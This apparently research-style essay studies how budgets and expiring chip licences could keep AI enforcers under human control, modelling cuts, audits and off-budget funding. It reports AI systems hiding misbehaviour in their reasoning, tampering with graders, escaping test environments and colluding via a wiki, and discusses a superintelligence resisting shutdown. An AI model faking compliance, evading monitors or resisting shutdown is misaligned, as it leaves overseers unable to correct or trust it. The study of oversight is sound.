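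American law doesn't require more. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. The version it approved would require neither location tracking nor remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). At the start of December the bill had not become law, and its supporters were trying to attach parts of it to the annual defence act.

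Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design, and longer to replace older chips. Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, could enforce licences sooner but would be easier to defeat. A purse-holder might not have to wait for all the world's older chips to be replaced, because it needs licences only on the chips its own enforcers use. But chip designers are unlikely to make a special product for a customer that wants 1,000 chips, so a scheme for enforcers would probably have to use hardware developed for export controls.

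### How long a licence should last

A short licence makes a budget cut take effect sooner, but it also creates more chances for a renewal to fail by accident. If each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing because of a lost message, a crashed server or a clerk's mistake, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one accidental outage in a year is 1 − 0.999^n, where n is the number of renewals that year.

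| Licence | Renewals a year | Chance of an accidental outage in a year | Longest wait for a cut to bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 12 | 1.2% | 30 days |
| 3 days | about 122 | 11% | 3 days |
| 1 day | 365 | 31% | 1 day |
| 3 days, with one spare stored | about 122 | 0.01% | 6 days |

The last row uses a suggestion from Petrie's 2024 paper to let a chip store several licences, which avoids needless interruptions. If the chip always holds the next licence as well as the current one, an outage requires two failures in a row. On these figures, a three-day licence with a spare is better than a 30-day licence in both respects.

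The improvement depends on the failures being independent, and the worst ones wouldn't be. If an attack took the issuing office offline for a week, every chip on three-day licences would stop, with or without a spare. Only about a quarter of the chips on 30-day licences with staggered renewal dates would stop. The length of a licence should therefore depend on how long the issuer might plausibly be offline. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to give people time to restore communications or carry the licences in by hand. Any larger emergency reserve would lengthen the wait for a cut by the same amount.

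Even three days is a long time for software, and longer than the Hugging Face intruder spent inside before its main attack. Enforcers that turned on their funders could do at least as much before a three-day licence ran out. If the off switch fails or nobody dares to use it, expiry limits only how long the misconduct can last.

### Cutting by degrees

A purse-holder that can only choose between full funding and none will hesitate to cut enforcers that do useful work, and the enforcers' operator will know it. The chip mechanisms allow smaller cuts, which are easier to make and to reverse. O'Gara and colleagues describe limits that restrict only one function of a chip, such as memory transfers, or that slow the chip without stopping it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes either shutting down or severely slowing a chip that has used up its quota. Even without a slowdown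 feature, the purse-holder can renew the licences of 700 chips out of 1,000 and let the other 300 lapse.

The weakness of a uniform cut is that the purse-holder sets its size but the enforcers choose what to give up. Enforcers that lost 30% of their compute could stop watching the smaller banks and keep doing whatever had provoked the cut. They might even drop the most visible service first so that the public would demand that the budget be restored.

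It is better to cut the budget item by item, starting with the items that protect nobody today. The budget holder could withdraw any training allowance at once, then freeze the number of copies, then remove credentials for the networks where the trouble occurred, and only then reduce the running compute. The banks would keep most of their protection through the early steps, while the enforcers would lose the means to grow. Restricting chips this selectively would require licences that permit only particular models or tasks, which Petrie mentions as future work. Until these exist, the operator would have to apply the finer limits.

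Computer scientists considered charging programs for their resources long before AI enforcers were a concern. In 1988 Mark Miller and K. Eric Drexler published a set of papers on "agoric systems", named after the Greek word for a marketplace. In these systems, programs bid for processor time and pay rent for the memory they occupy. A piece of data passes its rent on to the programs that use it, and if none of them will pay, the system deletes it, which clears out data that nobody needs. Miller and Drexler wanted to divide up resources efficiently without a central planner.

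Charging enforcers rent would make expiry automatic and let the budget holder make cuts as gradually as it liked, since the enforcers would have to shrink whenever it paid in less. But programs in an agoric system earn their rent by selling services to one another, so no single party can cut off the income of a program that has other customers. If the banks could pay the enforcers directly, a legislature's cut would only change who funded them. Enforcers could safely pay rent only if the grant were their sole income, and the market would then be an ordinary budget with more frequent payments.

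### Who holds the purse

A legislature can debate a grant in public and answer to voters for it, but it can't vote every three days. It would have to approve a larger grant, say for a quarter, and let an office issue short licences within it. That office would hold much of the power, because it could stop the enforcers early by withholding licences the legislature had funded, which is impoundment again, or keep them running by signing licences after the grant ended. The law would need to forbid both, and someone outside the office would have to check the licences it signs against the grant.

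A company can act faster. In October 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed in an interview that he would stop supplying a customer that was building dangerous AI, though he called the question hypothetical and said he would talk to the customer first. SMARTmania points out that nobody knows what criteria he would use. Refusing to sell more chips is also weaker than withdrawing a grant, because the customer keeps the chips it already has.

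Companies are also open to pressure. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and five days later the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. The following week NVIDIA created new senior posts for compliance and for national security and said both, along with its existing security chief, would report to Huang. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) cites a concern raised by Reuters that this concentrates power in the chief executive. None of this involved AI enforcers, but it shows how quickly a company's decisions can come to depend on one person and on a president who wants that person in place. If the company also operated the enforcers, the same executive would run the force and approve its budget.

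Several states could control the budget jointly, with every state's signature required for each licence. Scher and colleagues would give control of their agreement to a small council, at first only the United States and China, because a larger group would find it harder to change course. Giving every member a veto makes the enforcers easy to stop, but sometimes too easy. If five states must all sign and each has a 0.1% chance of missing any given renewal, then with three-day licences and no spares, the chance of an accidental outage in a year would be 46%. If any three of the five signatures were enough, it would fall to about one in a million.

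The majority rule, however, lets three states keep the enforcers running over the objections of the other two, and a thief would need only three keys. Under the veto, a state planning an attack with its own AI systems could first refuse to renew the enforcers' budget. Which rule is better depends on whether the members fear the enforcers more than they fear being without them.

No arrangement of signatures helps when whoever controls the budget wants the misconduct. Suppose a government has its enforcers read opposition politicians' messages under the pretext of searching for rogue AI. Even if the grants expire on schedule and the chips are counted honestly, the government renews the funding every time. The budget may even make matters worse, because the government can cut off models that refuse to read the messages and fund models that comply. Over several renewals, this selects for enforcers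 that will do whatever the government asks.

Sastry and colleagues listed the concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute, and recommended procedural safeguards for every such control. Dividing control of the budget is one such safeguard. Because each of the five governments has a veto, the enforcers can do only what all five will tolerate, which should rule out using them against any of the five. People whom none of the five represents get much less protection. Governments that agree on little else may all be content to have the enforcers watch dissidents, or to use them against a country that has no seat on the council.

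## Whether humans can aim the cuts at misconduct

Humans who hold the budgets of AI enforcers and want them to behave well have to find out which of them do. Lo and Zhao, in their draft of 18 November 2026, show how to calculate how accurate that judgement has to be. They wrote about AI systems in general and the humans who repair them after breakdowns, so their results need some adapting to apply to enforcers' budgets.

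### Lo and Zhao's model

The model divides time into cycles of training and deployment. In each cycle, an AI instance either spends part of its resources on a service to humans, such as maintaining infrastructure, or spends everything on copying itself. Lo and Zhao call the first behavior aligned and the second self-directed. These labels describe only behavior, so an aligned instance need not care about anybody.

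In a normal cycle, instances gain nothing from serving humans and multiply more slowly than self-directed ones. But occasionally a single failure takes down all the instances of a lineage at once. They then come back only if humans restore them or the lineage can restore itself. Humans try to restore the aligned instances but sometimes pick the wrong ones.

The model needs six symbols:

- f is the share of a lineage's instances that behave in the aligned way.
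- p is the chance that a cycle brings a shared failure.
- c is the cost of alignment, as a fraction of an instance's resources.
- s is the targeting accuracy. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- r is 2s − 1, the gap between those two probabilities. It is 0 if humans choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
- k is the ratio of own to human supply, meaning the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by the capacity humans offer it.

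Selection favours the lineage that grows fastest over many cycles. Growth compounds, so the quantity that matters is the average logarithm of growth, in which one near-extinction outweighs many good cycles. Leaving out terms that do not depend on f, that average is

p × log(1 − s + k + rf) + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf)

The left half is what the lineage recovers after a failure, and it rises with f. The right half is growth in normal cycles, and it falls with f. The two effects balance at

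f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of alignment as insurance, which is high when failures are common and good behaviour is cheap. Leakage is the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. Substitution is the help the lineage doesn't need because it can look after itself.

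### A worked example

Suppose a shared failure occurs in 10% of cycles, alignment uses 20% of an instance's resources, humans are right 90% of the time, and the lineage has no supply of its own. The hedge is then 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and leakage is 0.9 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.11. Under these assumptions, selection favours a lineage that behaves well about 39% of the time.

| Targeting accuracy | Own supply ÷ human supply | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
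|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.344 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 20% |
| 73.7% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

If humans are right less than about 74% of the time, the lineage gains nothing by behaving well, so their judgments work no better than coin tosses. The threshold also depends on how often shared failures occur. If they occur in only 2% of cycles, 90% accuracy produces no alignment, and humans need to be right about 92% of the time.

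The 39% figure is also low for a police force. Lo and Zhao separately calculate what share of AI conduct must be aligned for humans to survive alongside a growing AI population. If AI's influence on people can grow without limit, that share is the harm done by a self-directed instance divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from an aligned one. When harm and benefit are equal, half the conduct has to be aligned. An enforcer with access to bank networks could easily do four times as much harm by abusing that access as it does good by guarding the networks, which would raise the required share to 80%.

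Accuracy depends both on whether a purse-holder reaches the right verdict and on whether it acts on that verdict. Lo and Zhao combine the two probabilities into one figure. A purse-holder that judges correctly 90% of the time and follows its verdicts 95% of the time has a targeting accuracy of 86%. If political pressure meant that it followed them only 75% of the time, its accuracy would be 70%, which is too low to favour any good behaviour in the worked example.

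The example also uses fairly favourable numbers. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered plausible, always with no own supply. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations and enough for human survival in 2.4%. Restricting the draws to high accuracy raised these figures to 48.5% and 10.4%. They warn that the percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values, particularly how often shared failures happen.

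### When copies act together or multiply

The formula assumes that instances in a lineage decide independently, so the lineage can hedge by having some of each kind. But enforcers with the same weights will probably decide alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which every instance does the same thing in each cycle. Selection then favours either complete alignment or no alignment.

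With the worked example's numbers, complete alignment wins, which sounds better than 39%, but it wins narrowly. If the lineage can supply itself with even 2.4% of what humans offer, or if accuracy falls below 88%, selection favours complete self-direction. A purse-holder whose enforcers all come from one lineage would see perfect conduct until one of these limits was crossed, with little warning beforehand.

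Growth in the force can also reduce good behaviour. Lo and Zhao suppose that all instances share a fixed total of human help, so each gets less as their number rises. In the worked example where own supply is a tenth of human supply, the aligned share is 27.5%. It drops to 16% if the number of instances doubles and to zero if it doubles again, even though no instance has become better at looking after itself. The loss is permanent if the lineage can grow without any human help. Otherwise, failures keep cutting its numbers back and good behaviour can return.

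A cap on running copies would prevent this if somebody enforced it. Even so, a larger force would spread both the budget holder's chips and its inspectors more thinly. Ten inspectors who can follow 100 enforcers closely will make more mistakes with 1,000, so their accuracy would probably fall along with the help per copy.

Lo and Zhao also let a lineage spend resources on its own means of recovery. Aligned conduct yields r/c units of human restoration per unit spent, or 4 in the worked example. Once spending on self-reliance yields more than that, selection eliminates service to humans altogether instead of shifting resources gradually.

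### Who pays for the judging

Telling good AI systems from bad ones takes effort, and everybody benefits when somebody else does it. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people, those who make the effort to judge AI systems carefully and those who help them at random. If both benefit equally from well-behaved AI, the careful people gain no advantage from their extra effort, and selection eliminates them.

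Careful judging can last if the people who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people judge carefully to begin with. In the worked example, where careful judges are right 90% of the time, about 59% of people have to judge carefully before AI systems gain anything by behaving well. Below that level, careful judging brings no benefit, so people give it up, which makes it even less worthwhile for the rest.

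This evolution among humans would take generations, and Lo and Zhao admit that they leave out institutions such as governments, which raise taxes for this kind of shared benefit. But the same temptation can arise inside an institution within a single budget year. If five states jointly fund a force of enforcers, each would like the other four to pay for the inspectors.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes legislative committee staff who are stretched thin and cannot match the specialists in the agencies they oversee. It suggests that AI tools run by bodies such as the Government Accountability Office could make oversight cheaper, but acknowledges that no tool will help if legislators don't want to look. A partial answer would be to reserve part of every grant, say 5%, for inspection, so that any money for the enforcers also funds the people who check them.

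### Cuts that are too deep

Humans in the worked example help only after a breakdown, while a purse-holder decides at every renewal. Lo and Zhao's results on rewards show that this makes the purse-holder's job easier in one respect. If humans add a bonus worth 10% of an instance's normal earnings in normal cycles, with the same 90% accuracy, the aligned share rises from 39% to 73%. A 25% bonus makes up for everything an instance loses by behaving well, and selection then favours complete alignment.

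Their treatment of penalties is even closer to a budget cut, because it leaves out the breakdowns and lets humans reduce the resources of every instance they judge to be self-directed. If alignment costs 20% and humans judge correctly 90% of the time, a cut of about 24% is enough to make good behaviour advantageous. If humans remove all of an instance's resources, they need to be right only about 56% of the time, compared with 74% when they can act only after failures.

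So far this favours heavy cuts, but an enforcer can also avoid a cut by spending money to look well-behaved or to run somewhere the purse-holder has no control. Lo and Zhao assume that enforcers who succeed at either are never cut, while honest enforcers sometimes are by mistake. Deeper cuts make those mistakes cost honest enforcers more, and beyond a certain depth, faking good behaviour pays better than being honest.

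In their example, good behaviour uses 10% of an instance's resources, faking uses 15%, escaping uses 20%, and humans misjudge one case in ten. Good behaviour is then the best strategy only if the cut is between about 12% and 56%. With a 90% cut, an honest instance keeps about 82% of its normal growth on average, after the resources used on good behaviour and the occasional wrongful cut, while a faker keeps 85%.

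The upper limit on cuts exists because humans sometimes misjudge cases. If they misjudged one case in twenty instead of one in ten, the formula would allow any cut above about 11%, including a complete shutdown. A budget-holder that wants to make severe threats should therefore spend on better judgement first. If faking good behaviour takes fewer resources than behaving well, no cut of any size favours honest enforcers. This is a worry because enforcers' work is largely out of sight, and reporting careful monitoring may take much less compute than doing it.

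Lo and Zhao cite two cases of AI systems responding to evaluation in this way. In 2025 Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, the roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

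In all these results, lineages multiply out of what they earn. Publicly funded enforcers would not, because people would decide which lineages to fund, retrain or retire. That could make selection much faster. In one set of Lo and Zhao's simulations, an AI population typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to settle near the behaviour that selection favours, which at three months a cycle is at least 150 years. People who control the budget can replace a bad lineage in three months. They would still be selecting for whatever they can see, though, so fakers would remain a problem. A capable enforcer might also plan ahead, which Lo and Zhao's fakers don't do.

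### The bureau that knows its own costs

Lo and Zhao's model treats accuracy as a given number, but a real purse-holder's accuracy depends on what it knows. Much of that information will come from the enforcers or the agency that runs them. Economists have studied a similar problem in government departments for decades.

The classic account is *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), by the economist William Niskanen. He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget because salary, reputation, power and ease of management all grow with it. The bureau offers its sponsor an entire programme for a set budget, which the sponsor can only accept or reject. The bureau can therefore keep adding output until the sponsor is barely better off than with no programme.

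In Niskanen's example, a competitive industry would supply 100 units of a service for 10,000, and the buyers would get 5,000 more in value than they paid. A bureau would supply about 167 units for 19,444, which is exactly what they are worth to the sponsor. If demand is higher still, the bureau also becomes wasteful, and an analyst looking for savings can expect no help from it because it has no reason to find out or reveal its minimum costs.

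In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, Miller and Moe (1983) agreed with Niskanen that only the bureau knows its costs, but thought he had made the legislature strangely passive. His legislature tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of service, then lets the bureau choose the level. In Miller and Moe's version, a legislative committee makes the final choice at a set price per unit, and the outcome depends on whether the committee or the bureau speaks first. The table applies their formulas to Niskanen's numbers.

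| Arrangement | Units supplied | Budget | Sponsor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen's bureau chooses | 167 | 19,444 | 0 |
| Committee reveals what it would pay, then the bureau names a price | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Bureau reports its costs first, then the committee chooses | 83 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

When the bureau has to go first, it reports its true costs because it wants the biggest budget it can get at whatever price the committee later sets. If it offered to do less than it could at that price, it would give up money, and if it offered more, it couldn't deliver. But most of the gain comes from letting the committee decide, which suggests that whoever controls the budget should never accept a single all-or-nothing package from the enforcers' operator.

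Hiring a company instead of an agency wouldn't remove the problem. In Miller and Moe's analysis, a profit-maximising firm supplies too little rather than too much. With the same numbers, a contractor that knew what the committee was willing to pay would supply only 50 units at 150 each, and the sponsor's gain would be 1,250.

### Inflated threat reports

Miller and Moe's remedy works less well for enforcers. A legislature that debates its grants in public, as Hamilton wanted, can't easily hide how much it would be willing to grant. More seriously, Miller and Moe assume that the sponsor knows what a given amount of service is worth to it. The worth of a thousand chips of monitoring depends on how many attacks are coming, and the purse-holder would learn that mainly from the enforcers, who would also tell it how many resources protection takes.

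Niskanen expected bureaus to use this kind of opening, promoting themselves by citing a public "need" or a military "requirement" that has to be met whatever the cost. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, pointed out that the theory's result holds only if the bureau can charge its sponsor the most the sponsor would pay for each successive unit. Niskanen admitted in 1968 that good tests would be hard to design, and according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), he later changed the model in important ways. But an agency that writes the threat assessment is better placed than most to find out what its sponsor would pay, and to raise that amount.

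An AI enforcer may not want a larger budget, since it has no salary or reputation to enjoy. The managers of the agency that runs it do want one, and they may edit its reports. The reports can also be exaggerated without anyone intending it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) attributes the gap between an AI system and the officials it serves to technical causes rather than motives. If a developer trains enforcers by rewarding them for each threat they find, the enforcers will probably learn to find too many.

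The budget may make this worse. Suppose two lineages guard similar banks during a period with few attacks. One reports 40 attempted intrusions, and the other, counting the same kinds of event more loosely, reports 400. A purse-holder that funds according to reported need gives more compute to the exaggerator at each renewal, rewarding the fault it most needs to detect. Its accuracy is then below 50%, a case Lo and Zhao leave out because they assume that humans do at least as well as chance.

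### Ways to check the reports

The purse-holder could remove the enforcers' reward for exaggerating the threat by basing the budget on facts they do not report, such as the number of banks on the network. The budget would then respond to a real rise in attacks only if the purse-holder also had a threat estimate from somebody else.

Banks have their own security logs, insurers see claims, and other governments may share what they know. These sources help mainly with attacks that succeeded. Low losses could mean either that the enforcers are excellent or that there was little to stop. A purse-holder could learn more by planting test cases. It might stage 50 simulated break-ins and 50 harmless oddities among ordinary traffic, then count the break-ins the enforcers missed, to measure laziness, and the oddities they reported as attacks, to measure exaggeration. This method fails if the enforcers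 can recognise a test, and the OpenAI agents' interest in their grader suggests that capable systems will try to.

Audits of past reports are harder to game because the auditor chooses which ones to check after the enforcer has written them, but they can't cover everything. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that complete monitoring is rarely possible because it costs too much or takes skills that the overseer hired the agent to supply. It also argues that the speed and scale of AI agents make them even more expensive to monitor. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight can be so expensive that it defeats the purpose of using autonomous agents.

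Auditors can detect widespread false reporting by investigating a random sample of threat reports. Suppose enforcers file 1,000 reports in a quarter and auditors investigate 50. If a fifth of the reports are false, the chance that the auditors find no false ones is less than one in 50,000. If only 2% are false, that chance is more than a third. An audit of this size would therefore often miss a few invented emergencies, and a few might be enough to justify a larger grant.

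The auditors also need evidence that the enforcers did not produce. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* notes that agencies mostly control the records their legislative overseers rely on. An enforcer with access to a bank's systems could alter the logs that would expose it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) warns that deception by AI agents can prevent the people responsible for them from reliably monitoring their behaviour or giving them useful feedback. The banks should therefore copy their network records, as they are created, to storage that the enforcers cannot reach.

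Niskanen's preferred remedy was competition among several bureaus offering the same service. The legislature would move work between them according to performance, and antitrust rules would stop them dividing the work among themselves. Miller and Moe replied that competition does not necessarily improve matters. For enforcers, much depends on whether the purse-holder fixes the total grant. If the total can grow when the threat looks larger, two rival lineages would both gain from exaggerating it, so each would have a reason to go along with the other's exaggeration. If the total is fixed for the year, one lineage's gain is the other's loss, and each has a reason to expose the other's false reports. The purse-holder would still need a separate reserve for a real surge in attacks, and should release it only on evidence from outside the enforcers.

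Rivals can also check each other's conduct. If two lineages each judge 90% of cases correctly and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of cases and are right in nearly 99% of those. That would be well above every accuracy threshold in the worked example. But systems trained on similar data by similar methods will share many mistakes, and if they share all of them, the second opinion adds nothing. The lineages could also collude, as Hendrycks feared any coalition of AI police would. Even with full independence and no collusion, humans would have to settle 18 of every 100 cases, and a rival that profits from another's cut has a reason to make false accusations. The purse-holder therefore needs people who can read the raw records and reach a verdict without relying on either side.

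## Resources that enforcers obtain outside the budget

Even if a budget-holder identifies the misbehaving enforcers correctly and cuts their grant on time, they can keep operating if they have off-budget resources, meaning money, compute or energy that they obtained without a grant. In Lo and Zhao's worked example, enforcers no longer gain by behaving well once they can supply themselves with about a third of what humans offer. They might earn that supply, receive it as a gift, take it from somebody else, or live off a grant so large that it needs no renewal for years. Armies and police forces have done something like each of these.

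### Armies with money of their own

In 1985 China's leaders cut the budget of the People's Liberation Army and began to demobilise a million soldiers. The army had already started trading in weapons, and it expanded its businesses to make up the difference. Its holdings peaked in 1993 at about 20,000 firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Military-Owned Businesses* (2001). In 1997 these firms earned between $1 billion and $3 billion. The official defence budget for 1998 was roughly $11 billion, so business added roughly a tenth to a quarter to it.

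The Chinese army's businesses led to smuggling and corruption. The country's leaders knew this but, according to *To Get Rich Is Unprofessional* (2003), could not find the money to replace the firms' income. On 22 July 1998 President Jiang Zemin ordered the army to give up commerce anyway. *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations* (Mulvenon, 2001) found that most senior commanders supported the order in principle but expected generous compensation.

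The army had long understated its profits to keep its taxes low. Before the order, it told the government that its firms made only 3.5 billion yuan on revenue of 150 billion. The 1999 defence budget then reportedly included just 3 billion yuan for the lost income. Officers complained that the government had duped them, although the sum was close to the profit the army had reported. The dispute eased only after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and the government planned much larger budgets for later years.

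Some units hid profitable firms under branches that inspectors weren't checking, and others transferred firms to officers' relatives. An audit in early 1999 found that the army had kept about 15% of its businesses. The order to give up businesses also had large exceptions. About 5,000 firms were transferred, while some 10,000 industrial enterprises and firms employing soldiers' dependents carried on as before, and the air force kept its airline. The army did not announce an end to all paid services until July 2019, according to *Business activities of the Chinese military*.

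This is a good argument for forbidding AI enforcers any outside income from the start. Once a force depends on such income, the people who control its budget have to compensate it for giving that income up, and only the force knows how much the income is worth. People already in that position could at least compensate the operator only for income on which it had paid tax, as China did by accident.

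A 1958 law, later strengthened by the military government of Augusto Pinochet, gave Chile's armed forces 10% of the export sales of Codelco, the state copper company. The claim was legal, but it is the nearest military equivalent to seizure, because Codelco couldn't refuse to pay and the armed forces were in power when their claim grew. The payments rose and fell with the price of copper, from a minimum of about $180 million a year to nearly $1 billion, regardless of what the forces needed or did. The law was also secret for most of its existence. Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 20.977* (2016) ordered its publication.

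Chile replaced the copper law in September 2019 with a multi-year defence fund that had its own guaranteed contribution. UNOFAR, a group of retired officers, says in its complaint *Inconsistencias con las instituciones de la Defensa Nacional* that the purpose was to keep this money away from political pressure and the annual budget debate. But the 2024 budget bill suspended the contribution for a year, according to Libertad y Desarrollo's *Minuta Presupuesto 2024 Ministerio de Defensa* (2023). The legislature could stop the payments with one article in a budget law because the money now passed through the treasury. The fund was due to receive about $488 million in 2025 and $490 million in 2026, and Libertad y Desarrollo (2025) counted 2026 as only the second year in which it had an allocation.

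A gift is harder to stop, because the giver may want to keep it secret. In October 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Nicaraguan rebels known as the Contras. National Security Council staff sought money elsewhere, and some argued that the ban did not cover their office. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, and nearly $4 million more came from the profits of secret arms sales to Iran. When members of Congress asked about press reports in 1985, officials denied them. The scheme became public in late 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a crew member, and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. Courts overturned the two best-known convictions, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials.

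AI enforcers could receive gifts that look harmless, such as free cloud credits from a technology company or spare chips from an allied government. Each donor would then control some of the enforcers' resources, and nobody would have to publish the donor's conditions. A ban on gifts should therefore cover anything that reaches the enforcers, from any source and through any office. The American ban named the agencies that could not spend, which left room to argue about which agencies it covered.

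### A grant too large to withhold

The US Constitution's two-year limit on military funding applies only to armies, so Congress can fund a police force for as long as it likes. In July 2025, Congress gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants, $75 billion on top of a normal budget of about $10 billion a year.

In January 2026 federal immigration officers shot and killed two US citizens in Minneapolis. Senate Democrats refused to pass the annual budget for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, unless the administration accepted new limits, such as requiring a judge's warrant to enter homes and banning officers from wearing masks. The department's funding lapsed on the night of 13 February. Luhby (2026), in *A partial government shutdown has hit the Department of Homeland Security*, reported that more than 93% of the staff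 of ICE and the border agency would keep working.

Before the shutdown, a summary from Democratic Senator Patty Murray's office, quoted in CBS News' *ICE and CBP would keep operating during a shutdown*, warned that both agencies would keep operating on the 2025 money "without any of the constraints imposed by an enacted funding bill". Refusing the annual budget therefore let the agencies keep that money without the conditions. The burden fell on other parts of the department, including airport security officers, who worked for weeks without pay. After 59 days, the Democrats had won none of the changes they sought, according to KIOS's *How a $75 billion windfall from Congress has insulated ICE* (2026).

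In June Republicans passed a law giving immigration enforcement roughly $70 billion more, available until the end of fiscal year 2029. The House vote was 214 to 212. According to KPBS's *ICE is now funded through end of Trump's term* (2026), the law did not require officers to wear body cameras, although both parties supported them.

Lett (2026), in *The One Big Beautiful Bill Made ICE Shutdown-Proof and Eroded Fiscal Norms*, explains that having to approve spending each year forces the parties in Congress to compromise, and that granting money in advance removes that pressure. ICE did nothing improper to get its reserve. A majority in Congress voluntarily gave up the check, and a later majority could take the money back only by passing a new law over a likely veto.

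A legislature could make the mistake of buying AI enforcers their chips outright. Giving them 1,000 chips funds the force in advance for as long as the chips last, apart from the electricity. Expiring licences prevent this only if the issuing office can't hand out several years' worth at once, so the law should cap how many unused licences a chip may store.

### AI systems with an income

Some writers would deliberately give AI enforcers their own source of resources. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the powers that build the peacekeeping superintelligence might give it its first forces and resources. It would stop anyone from building a rival it could not control and keep improving itself so that the limit on other countries' AI could rise. The author is undecided about how to pay for this improvement but thinks it might be reasonable to let the system earn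 resources in the world economy by ethical means.

The night watchman would also prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure its makers agree on in advance. The author thinks this procedure should be difficult and require a consensus of the major powers. Otherwise, a country planning an invasion would begin by disabling the night watchman.

An enforcer that depends on a budget stops unless people keep funding it, whereas one with an income and a right to resist shutdown continues by default. The night watchman continues unless all the major powers agree to stop it, so a single power that liked its conduct could keep it running. The proposal assumes that people have basically learned to build AI they can trust. If they have, losing the budget check may do little harm, but a budget guards against the possibility that they haven't.

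In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give another reason to let AI systems have property. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold money and compute, make contracts and be sued, and every official act would carry a digital certificate traceable to its human owners. Because an AI needs compute for almost any goal, the scholars expect the AIs running an A-corp to avoid harms for which the company would owe damages, and to share control only with AIs whose goals match their own.

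Fines may be a sensible way to govern an AI that trades or writes software, but they suit enforcers badly. A fine works because somebody stronger than the company will collect it, and it's unclear who would do that if the company is the police force. The fine also comes after the harm and leaves the company with the rest of its chips.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) treats it as a problem that agents without financial autonomy "remain dependent on human sponsors", and it describes payment systems through which they could rent processors and hire other agents. The budget proposal works only if enforcers stay dependent in this way.

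It is doubtful that agents can support themselves yet. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that covers these costs can still lose its only host, so to stay independent it must also start new copies faster than others can shut them down.

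Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that its maker reports costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and running costs would just about support itself. But they also cite a 2025 test in which the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of freelance projects, though newer models probably do better. As of April 2026, they thought the economics explained why no fully self-sufficient agent existed, and expected falling costs to change that.

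Enforcers would need far more than $200 a week. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a third of the 1,000 chips in the bank-monitoring example would cost about $110,000 a week, or $1.4 million a quarter. Enforcers would have trouble earning that much from blog posts, but it is a small sum for a system that already holds credentials to a country's banks, so theft is a more serious worry than honest trade.

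The newsletter Hyperdimensional considers AI agents that pay their own bills inevitable, and expects many to turn to crime because competition would push pay for honest online work down to subsistence. It still opposes a complete ban, because that would also drive law-abiding agents out of the legitimate economy. It would rather give every agent a permanent identity, so that sellers could refuse criminal agents and authorities could freeze their assets. The objection to a ban has little force for public enforcers, because a government can forbid its own police to take private work without outlawing such work for everyone else.

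### What the OpenAI agents obtained in 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, but they did not copy their weights elsewhere or look for other compute, according to Hyperdimensional. The weights stayed on machines that OpenAI controlled and could have cut the power to.

About a month earlier, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had obtained a communication channel by writing on an obscure German wiki, although their task allowed them only to read from the internet. Clark's *Import AI 472* describes some 18,000 posts in which they asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Outside researchers discovered the posts. The activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, and the company has since acknowledged the incident.

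In both cases the limits on network access failed and the agents remained on compute that their operator supplied. This is only weak evidence that limiting compute is safer than limiting network access. OpenAI was still paying for the agents' compute, so neither incident shows what agents would do as their funding ran out. In tests by Air and colleagues, models copied themselves to other machines, which suggests that at least some systems could leave their operator's compute.

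Outsiders detected both incidents, so a budget holder that relied on the operator's own reports might have learned of either one late or not at all.

### Closing off the other sources

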